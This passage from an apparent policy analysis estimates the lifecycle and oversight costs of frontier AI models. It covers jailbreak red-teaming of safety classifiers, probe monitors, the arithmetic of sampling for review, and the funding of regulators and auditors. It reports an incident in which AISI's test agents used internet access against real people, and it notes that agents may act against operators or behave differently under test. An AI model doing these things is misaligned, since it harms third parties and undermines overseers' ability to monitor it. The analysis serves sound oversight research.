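The first premise is usually true for weapons, where operating and support make up about 70% of lifecycle cost. For AI models, it depends on what counts as the purchase. Most spending comes either after the final training run or in research that isn't counted in the run's cost. But if the purchase price includes all the research, the share that comes later is closer to half. In Sevilla and colleagues' middle case, inference, staff, marketing and administration together make up 53% of GPT-5's cost.

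The company accounts for a single year give inference a lower share, from 5% to 40%, but they understate it because these companies are growing so fast. Each year's R&D spending goes toward models that more people will use the next year. OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 ($7.81 billion) was close to its cost of running models in 2025 ($7.5 billion), which again suggests a share of about half. Older energy figures are higher. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and a 65% share for a language model at Meta in 2022. However, energy figures leave out research salaries, and these ones predate reasoning models.

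The second premise is weaker. A model's size roughly fixes how many operations each token takes, but after release a developer can still cut running costs by shortening the model's reasoning, sending easy questions to a smaller model or finding more efficient software. The developer also cannot foresee demand. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and in the third quarter it had to spend $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

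Early decisions do fix the company's bill for capacity. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing services and equipment, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. These commitments will outlast many models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of any one model.

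The conclusion has a bigger problem, even if both premises hold. Congress weighs the later cost of a fighter because taxpayers will pay it. A private developer pays for its own servers, and its investors lose money if it underestimates the bill, so a safety regulator has no budget to protect. The regulator should care about burdens on other people, but those are mostly harms, which the developer's spending does not measure.

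A developer's costs can rise without its models becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter, partly because it rented chips at higher prices. Hazard can also grow faster than cost. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work, with proportionally more chances for something to go wrong.

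Cost estimates also go out of date faster for AI models than for aircraft. The Pentagon can estimate the cost of an aircraft over decades and review it every few years. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months, so even the yearly update that the Pentagon asks of software programmes could have missed that whole period. Inference prices also fall quickly enough to make an estimate from release day obsolete. Discounting can change which of two bridges has the lower lifetime cost, but it hardly matters here, because at 7% a year a cost four months away loses only about 2% of its value.

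One part of the analogy holds. A regulator who examines a model only at training does so before anyone knows how many people will use it, with what tools and on what budget per task. That is a good reason to examine it again after release, but the regulator should then look at how the model is used and how it behaves rather than at how much the developer has spent.

### Replacement and retirement

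Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's underlying model within three months. But a model that has lost its lead may stay in service. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside GPT-5. A model's life could therefore end when a successor replaces it as the flagship, when the developer closes access, or when someone deletes the last copy, and each endpoint gives a different lifetime cost.

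An old version of a model can still do harm even if it has few users. People keep finding ways around its safeguards, while the developer's best engineers have probably moved on to its successor. If the model is hosted, shutting it down would remove that risk but impose costs on the businesses that built on it.

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes those costs. A company's agent combines a model with instructions, tools and internal data, and swapping the model can break tasks that used to work, even if the new model is better overall. On a test of 100 requests, each of two models solved cases that the other missed. The company should therefore check the new version against a written list of what it must still do, then repair what has failed. Experts have to spend time labelling examples, reviewing results and redoing work. Testing also takes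 longer because results vary by chance. In one study the paper cites, 13% of hard coding tasks typically changed between pass and fail when researchers reran an unchanged agent. The paper proposes a procedure but does not measure what replacement costs, so nobody can yet put a figure on this part of a model's disposal.

Customers also pay to maintain a model while they use it. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) cites a rule of thumb from the consultancy Gartner that organisations should budget 15% to 25% of initial development cost each year for model maintenance. At that rate, maintenance spending would equal the initial development cost after four to seven years. The rule is meant for companies that deploy AI in their business and gives little guidance on the makers of leading models.

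Disposing of a model costs the developer almost nothing, whereas a warship has to be dismantled and decontaminated. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one ordinary hard disk, so keeping it costs almost as little as deleting it, apart from security. Weights stolen a year after the model's retirement would still run as well as before, so the archive needs the same protection as a model in service.

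### Open-weight models

A developer cannot set a retirement date for an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. American companies such as Fireworks run it on their own servers and sell access. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. These companies could continue using the models even if Moonshot closed its own service.

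In the 2018 formula, Moonshot paid C, but others pay many of the later terms. Moonshot's accounts would leave out what they spend on servers, staff and further training. Following the Pentagon's rule of counting every cost, whichever budget pays it, would require someone to collect figures from all of them, including people who run private copies and report to nobody. It is also unclear whether Composer's running costs should count toward the lifetime cost of Kimi K2.5 or that of a new model. Without a last year of service, the present-value formula has no value for T, so even complete accounts to date would not give a lifetime cost.

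Running costs limit who can use the largest open models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to hold its parameters, or at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company can spread that expense over many customers, but few individuals could afford it. On the same assumption, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs only about 20 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. Running costs also fall as computing becomes cheaper, so more people may be able to run a dangerous open model years after its release than on the first day.

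The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it. The US Army struggled to get a software fix onto its own gun mounts even though it knew which units had them, whereas Moonshot has no list of everyone who holds a copy of Kimi K3.

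## What monitoring and oversight cost during deployment

Oversight cost includes all spending on evaluating, monitoring, auditing and correcting a model, whether the developer or someone else does the work. Company accounts rarely list it separately because it is part of larger bills for computing, staff and contractors. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. These costs grow in different ways, so one percentage cannot describe them all.

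### The parts of the bill

Over a model's life, oversight cost can be written as

O = V × E + T × m + A × h + U × R + N × I + K × X

where O is the total and each term multiplies a number of items by the average cost of one:

| Part | Number | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation before release | V, versions released | E, one full evaluation |
| Automated monitoring | T, tokens the model processes | m, monitoring one token |
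| Human review | A, alerts that reach a person | h, reviewing one alert |
| Repeat evaluation | U, updates that need new tests | R, one round of repeat tests |
| Incident response | N, incidents | I, containing, investigating and fixing one |
| Outside audit | K, audits | X, one audit |

The cost of monitoring a model grows in proportion to its use. The cost of reviewing alerts usually does too, because a monitor that flags a fixed share of traffic produces twice as many alerts when traffic doubles. An evaluation costs about the same however many people use the model. A $1 million evaluation is 0.025% of a $4 billion lifetime serving cost, but 10% of a $10 million one.

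The formula counts only spending, not the harm that oversight fails to prevent or the burden on users when a safeguard refuses a harmless request.

### Evaluation before release and after updates

Evaluators seldom publish the price of a full evaluation, but figures exist for some of its parts. Automated tests can be cheap. AISI's hacking runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost about $10,000.

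Testing with skilled attackers costs more. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes tests of a system that blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the safeguards. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would be worth more than $300,000. Anthropic then ran a public challenge in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and four of them shared $55,000 in prizes. The prizes came to about $15 for each hour spent, so they understate the cost of the work.

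Those hours went into testing one safeguard against one class of misuse. A full evaluation also covers risks such as hacking and deception, and needs staff to design the tests and interpret the results, so it could plausibly cost millions of dollars.

According to Liu and colleagues, a change of tools or users can require a repeat evaluation, so repeat evaluations can outnumber new models. They cite an experiment in which researchers revised the software around a model without changing the model. The original agent scored 65.8% on 236 tasks. When the researchers always adopted the revision that had done best in trials, the score fell to 56.1%. When they first weighed each revision's gains against its new failures, the score was 66.5%.

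Interrupted tests raise the cost of oversight because, under the rules Liu and colleagues propose, a test that did not run cannot count as a pass. In one of their trials, usage limits interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. Retesting only the functions that depend on a change would cost less, but they leave open when that is as reliable as a full retest.

### What automated monitoring adds to serving costs

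Anthropic has published the longest series of figures for a deployed safeguard. The safeguard's first version used one classifier to check what users wrote and another to check the model's answers. Together, the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

Attackers could still split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with an "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more than the first version.

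They then put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one costs about a third as much to run. It checks all the traffic and sends only about 10% on to the larger one. The average cost per exchange is therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that average because it reads all the traffic.

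The latest version replaces the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

| Version of Anthropic's safeguard | Extra compute |
| --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025) | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads both | about 36% |
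| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | about 7% |
| Probe, then a probe and a larger classifier together (2026) | about 1% |

The two middle figures are calculated from the cost ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report. They are approximate, partly because Anthropic guarded different models in different tests, and the same classifier's cost is a smaller percentage of a larger model's cost.

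If a model costs $4 billion to serve over its life, roughly Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for the GPT-5 period, monitoring would cost $40 million at 1% of the serving cost and $960 million at 24%. The cheaper system also worked better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

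Google had similar results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the company's probes outperformed language models as monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probes were least certain to a language model appeared to reduce errors further, although the margins of error were wide.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in hacking sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. It slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once, but it ran on an additional chip. At one byte each, Beam's 501 billion parameters would need at least seven 80-gigabyte chips, so an eighth could add up to 14% to the hardware needed to run one copy.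 The probe has only about 350,000 trainable parameters, so many copies of Beam could probably share that chip.

Some monitoring takes more compute than this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. In some launches, this safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts as it learns about the risks, so compute use may be highest just after release.

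A monitor as large as the model it watches would cost even more. Anthropic charges a fifth as much for Opus 5.5 to read a token as to write one. Having a second copy read every conversation once would therefore add 20% to the bill if nearly all the text were output, and 100% if nearly all of it were input. Any reasoning by the monitor would add to this cost. Alfano and colleagues think that having a second language model check every step of an agent's work is often impractical.

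The 1% figure therefore applies to a narrow task. Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with a few kinds of weapons, and the Beam probe screens for misuse related to hacking. A developer that wanted to catch fraud, sabotage or an agent exceeding its instructions would need more monitors, some of them much more expensive.

### Human review

As automated monitoring gets cheaper, human review can become the larger expense. Suppose a model handles 100 billion exchanges for its $4 billion, or four cents each, and a monitor flags 0.05% of them, or 50 million. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each alert, the reviews cost $250 million, more than six times the cost of automated monitoring at 1% of the $4 billion.

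Developers can avoid most of this by having the system refuse flagged requests automatically, as Anthropic's classifiers do, though users are then refused when a request is wrongly flagged. Automatic refusal works less well for an agent halfway through a long job, because someone may have to find out what it was doing and why. Developers already assign people to examine suspicious activity by agents used inside their own companies.

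False alarms can overwhelm reviewers when real misuse is rare. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. If 100 sessions in a million are harmful and the probe catches 93 of them, a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce about 50,000 false alerts, so reviewers would open roughly 540 alerts for each real case. The harmless sessions in that test were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce a lower rate, but even 0.5% would mean about 50 false alerts for each real one.

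Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, offers a rare attempt to price the whole arrangement for one firm. Goujon, who works at IBM France, models a company whose agents deal with faults in a computer system of 500 components, at 36,500 events a year:

| Yearly cost | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two full-time staff who set and audit the agents' rules | €270,000 | 60% |
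| Software for enforcing rules and keeping records | €150,000 | 33% |
| Inference | €30,222 | 7% |
| Total | €450,222 | 100% |

Goujon assumed every parameter, and the figures do not describe any real company. In the model's pessimistic scenario, inference rises to 12% of the total and the staff's share falls to 51%. The split also depends on how the model treats the cost of supervising the agents' actions, which Goujon puts at €337,808 a year but subtracts from the savings. If it were counted as a cost, people would account for 77% of the total and inference for less than 4%.

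These proportions would not hold for a large developer. At the same ratio of staff to inference, a company that spent $4 billion on inference would spend about $36 billion on governance staff. The cost of Goujon's two employees is mostly fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as the system grows, while the cost of supervision grows with the amount of work the agents do.

### Incidents and outside audits

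The cost of incident response varies widely, since one incident may need a few hours' work and another may stop a whole programme. AISI had an expensive incident in 2026, when agents in one of its hacking tests used their internet access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, and several of its teams worked on security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how they design tests. AISI reported the incident in August and could resume most testing around the start of October. It has not put a figure on the cost, which would include staff time and the tests it could not run in the meantime.

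Outside audits cost more when the auditor has more to inspect. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. Three of these claims are that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models, that they would detect agents running without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. An auditor could check the claims without reading most of the traffic. The amount of work would depend more on how many separate systems the developer runs and how often it changes them than on the volume of traffic.

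### Detecting a failure and stopping every instance

Detecting a type of failure and intercepting it have very different costs. A developer detects a type of failure by learning that it happens, and can then measure and fix it, but interception requires stopping each instance before it does harm.

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases include no failure is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that must be no more than 0.05, which gives

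n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. At $5 a review, the cost is:

| Failure rate | Cases to review | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | $150 billion |

The number of jobs a reviewer needs to check to find a failure does not depend on how many jobs the agents do. To find a failure that happens once in 100,000 jobs, the reviewer needs to check 300,000, whether the agents do 100 million jobs a month or 10 billion. But at 100 million jobs a month, it would take 25 years just to collect enough jobs to find a failure that happens once in 10 billion.

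The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. At $10 a run, finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs costs $30,000, and finding one that occurs once in 100,000 runs costs $3 million.

The rule holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of failures, the number of cases needed rises to 3/(p × d), so a reviewer who misses half needs twice as many. The reviewer must also spread the cases over time. A review of 300,000 cases from a single month would probably miss a flaw that ruins one job in 1,000, but only in one month out of 100. A review of 3,000 cases every month would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw in the month it appeared.

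To stop every failure, a developer has to check every case, so the cost of monitoring rises with traffic. Even then, if agents fail 1,000 times a month and a monitor catches 93% of the failures, 70 still do harm.

The check also has to finish in time to prevent harm. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. By then, a user reading along might have seen part of the answer. An agent's commands are easier to stop if the system holds each one until a monitor approves it, though this adds some delay.

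*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) uses similar reasoning against the human oversight that the draft EU AI Act required. People cannot examine every output of a large system, so they must rely on samples, which easily miss rare failures. They may also react too late. The paper concludes that human oversight helps only with systematic failures that someone recognises as systematic. This is a good objection to relying on people to intercept failures, but people could still review samples while automated monitors check every output.

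Different legal duties therefore call for different kinds of monitoring:

| Duty | Checking it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Measure how often a model gives politically biased answers | A random sample |
| Show that an update has not made a common failure more frequent | Samples from before and after the update |
| Report every serious incident | A check of all cases, which may come afterwards |
| Refuse help with biological weapons, or stop an agent from deleting files | A check of all cases before they take effect |

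The third duty may take less monitoring in practice, because developers will learn of some serious incidents from victims or customers. A later check can also limit the damage. For example, OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning in the background so that users don't have to wait, and can still step in if it finds something unsafe.

### Whether oversight is underfunded after release

One argument for basing rules on a model's later costs is that developers spend too little on oversight once a model is on sale. This is plausible, because a developer earns the revenue from extra use while much of the possible harm falls on others. But the leading developers' accounts do not separate oversight from other spending, so nobody outside the companies can compare what they spend with what is needed. AISI's incident is some evidence that monitoring can lag behind risk, since even a government body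 that specialises in dangerous capabilities strengthened its real-time monitoring only after its agents had caused trouble.

Low spending on monitoring is weak evidence of neglect, because the cost of monitoring is falling. Anthropic cut the extra compute its classifiers need from 23.7% in the first version to about 1% in the latest, while improving protection. A regulator that judged the company by its monitoring budget would have seen a decline of about 96%.

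Other findings from 2026 suggest that some kinds of monitoring will need more money. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Its evidence comes from pre-release tests of leading models.

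In the sampling rule, d gets smaller as monitoring gets harder. If the share of failures that reviewers recognise falls from 80% to 20%, they need to review four times as many cases to find the same failure. Cheaper monitoring per token does not help if the monitor can no longer detect failures in the text it processes.

Developers can recover some monitorability by using more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper published by OpenAI, finds that models are generally easier to monitor when they write out longer reasoning, and calls the added cost a "monitorability tax". This would be included in the cost of running the model, so an accountant looking for oversight spending would probably miss it.

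The cheap probes and AISI's warning mostly concern different problems. Anthropic's and Reflection AI's probes are designed to detect people misusing a model, and researchers can train them on many examples of harmful requests. AISI is more concerned with agents that act against their operators' wishes. Researchers have fewer real examples of this, and the agents may behave differently when they detect a test. Savings on misuse detection are therefore weak evidence that monitoring agents is getting cheaper, and any funding shortfall is more likely in agent monitoring. An auditor could check for a shortfall by staging unauthorised actions inside a developer's systems and counting how many the monitors catch.

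## Who pays for oversight over a model's life

Someone has to oversee a model for as long as people can run it, but the developer may stop earning money from it much sooner or go bankrupt. Nuclear plants and mines pose the same problem. Governments use taxes to pay for overseeing these sites, charge companies fees during operation, require companies to save for closure, or require a bond or insurance policy that pays when the company cannot.

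### Fees at the nuclear regulator

When taxes fund a regulator, the legislature sets its budget. The companies the regulator supervises cannot withhold that money, but the public pays for the supervision of private firms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, must by law recover about 100% of its budget from its licence holders, apart from certain excluded activities.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out the calculation. Congress approved a budget of $971.5 million. The NRC subtracted $152.6 million for excluded work, such as general homeland security and preparing rules for advanced reactors. After small billing adjustments, it had to collect $818.8 million:

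- Service fees bring in $188.2 million. A company pays them for work on its own licence or plant, usually by the hour.
- Annual fees bring in the other $630.6 million. Each operating reactor pays $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, so the country's 94 reactors supply about 83% of this money.

Because Congress fixes the budget first, the NRC cannot spend more by charging more. Its hourly rate rose by 5.9% in 2026, from $318 to $337. The NRC calculates the rate by dividing staff and overhead costs by the hours that technical staff work directly on the agency's main tasks. The agency expected to have about 121 fewer of those staff, mostly because of resignations, so each remaining hour had to cover more overhead.

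Hourly billing gives a regulator little financial reason to finish quickly. The 2026 rule therefore caps the service fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports fee reform, doubted that caps would make reviews more efficient and asked the NRC to drop them. Once fees reach the cap, the applicant also pays nothing more for extra checking, which difficult designs need most.

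### Drug companies and the FDA

Before 1992, American taxpayers paid for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. The agency had too few reviewers, and approval often took more than two years. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for meeting target dates. In fiscal year 2026, companies paid about $4.7 million for each application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each approved product. The annual fees supply 80% of fee revenue, which protects the FDA's income in years with few applications.

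Reviews became faster, but the FDA came to depend on the companies' fees, which pay for roughly two thirds of its spending on human drugs. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the fees and its own performance goals with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis.

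For the first ten years that the FDA collected fees from drug companies, it could spend them on reviewing applications but not on monitoring side effects after a drug went on sale. Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. An AI regulator that charged only for reviews before release would have the same gap in funding. The gap would be worse for AI because a model's tools, users and safeguards keep changing after release.

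### The European fee on large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges a yearly fee to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the total among the providers, mainly by number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, and the others cover any shortfall, up to their own caps. The first year's fees totaled about €45 million.

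Net income is profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies paying for the rest. The formula would work badly for AI developers. OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2025 than it received in revenue, so it would have owed nothing. A developer would need €2 billion in profit before it could owe €1 million.

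Meta and TikTok challenged the 2023 fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a more formal rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. It did not reject charging by number of users, and it kept the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure. AI companies would have even more to dispute about the count, because one API customer may serve a million people.

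### Saving for closure

A closed reactor earns nothing but remains radioactive, so before a nuclear plant starts operating, its owner must arrange money for closing it, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General (NRC OIG). The owner can use a trust fund or a guarantee from a parent company, for example. A formula sets the minimum amount for each type of reactor, and owners adjust it every year for the cost of labour, energy and burying waste. They report on their funds every two years and must correct any shortfall by the next report.

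The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) reports that the funds for the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. The funds for another 23 reactors that were closing had $11.5 billion left. The staff found no shortfalls at the operating reactors.

That is a good record, although the test is easier to pass than it sounds. NRC staff write that the required minimum does not represent the actual cost of closure and assures only "the bulk of the funds". It also covers only radiological work, so an owner may need more money to store spent fuel and demolish uncontaminated buildings. The funds also depend on financial markets. After the 2008 crash, the NRC found shortfalls at about two dozen reactors.

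When a fund is short, someone else may have to pay. The owner of Peach Bottom Unit 1 in Pennsylvania told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it would adjust charges that electricity customers cannot avoid. The regulator also has to make sure companies spend the money on closure. NRC OIG's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* recommended closer review of that spending, more financial expertise and written procedures.

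Decades of investment growth make these funds affordable. For reactors that are closing, the NRC lets owners assume growth of at most 2% a year above inflation. At that rate, an owner needs to set aside only 45 cents for each dollar due in 40 years. A developer that retires an AI model after four years would have to set aside 92 cents per dollar when it releases the model.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

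American coal companies must post a bond before opening a surface mine. The regulator estimates the cost of hiring someone else to restore the land. Usually a surety company, which works much like an insurer, promises to pay that amount if the miner does not do the work. The miner pays the surety a yearly premium, and the regulator releases the bond as the miner restores the land.

Some states let large miners "self-bond", or promise to pay without outside backing. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion in self-bonds outstanding. The companies later replaced most of these bonds with better security, but the states had come close to holding worthless guarantees. GAO advised Congress in 2018 to abolish self-bonding. An AI developer's written promise to maintain an old model would be a self-bond, and it would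 be least reliable when the developer was short of money.

Insurance covers harm to other people. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must buy the most liability cover that private insurers offer, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for anything beyond that. The Fukushima accident cost well over $100 billion, so the public could bear most of the cost of an accident on that scale.

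Insurers also inspect nuclear plants, because they lose money if a plant is badly run. The main attraction of compulsory insurance for AI is that it would give insurers the same reason to inspect. But insurers need a record of past losses to set premiums, and they depend on most customers not having accidents at the same time. Neither condition holds well when a single flaw can affect every copy of a model, and some insurers have already tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

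### Who pays the people checking AI companies

Taxpayers fund the main government bodies that test or supervise advanced models, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, AISI in Britain and the European Commission's AI Office. The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the yearly platform fee. Donors pay for much of the work of nonprofit groups, which have some of the deepest access to developers' internal systems.

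In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Its funders include foundations, individuals and AISI, but it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

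*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is still not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Better funding would not fix this last problem, which seems the most serious because a bank cannot make a government examiner leave.

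Anthropic also influences what the public learns. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, though a report about the speed of a company's research naturally contains more commercial secrets.

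OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for compute and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

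Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, instead produces findings primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Banning assessors from holding a developer's shares would not address the conflict of interest that arises when the developer might one day want to buy the assessor.

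Other researchers complain more about access than about money. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

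Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. In early December they agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor model safety. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

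If the companies hire their own auditors, each will choose, pay and be able to replace the people who check it. Financial auditing shows the danger. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from its other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit.

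AI evaluators have tried safeguards of their own. AVERI, a nonprofit, audited Google DeepMind without pay and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The research group FAR.AI does accept paid consulting work. In its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from developers and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

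An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money avoids pressure from them but depends on donors, who have no obligation to give more as the companies grow. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish a critical evaluator by withholding money. Together, the companies could still favour lenient evaluators, so someone outside the industry should choose who receives the money.

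### What to base a fee on

A government could also charge developers directly. Suppose an AI regulator needs $100 million a year from two companies. One runs a popular chatbot. The other sells agents that write software and manage computer networks, and it has far fewer customers. The table shows what each would pay if the regulator divided the bill in proportion to one measure:

| Fee base | Chatbot company | Agent company | Chatbot company pays | Agent company pays |
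| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $9 billion | $1 billion | $90 million | $10 million |
| Users | 495 million | 5 million | $99 million | $1 million |
| Inference compute per year | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | $40 million |
| Evaluations per year | 4 | 6 | $40 million | $60 million |

The agent company's bill ranges from $1 million to $60 million across the rows, although its models and the regulator's work stay the same. It pays almost nothing under a fee based on users, even though agents that can run commands may need closer supervision than chatbots.

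A fee based on inference compute would cover a developer's internal use if the rules counted it. But the fee would also rise when a model writes out longer reasoning, even though longer reasoning generally makes the model easier to monitor. Regulators would also have to check companies' inference compute, which companies do not now publish.

Charging per evaluation matches the regulator's work most closely, but it gives a company a reason to avoid evaluations, for example by describing a major update as a minor one. A fee based on revenue is easier to verify, because accountants already audit revenue, and it reflects a company's ability to pay. But it misses models that earn nothing, and a company such as Google would have to decide how much of its search revenue comes from AI.

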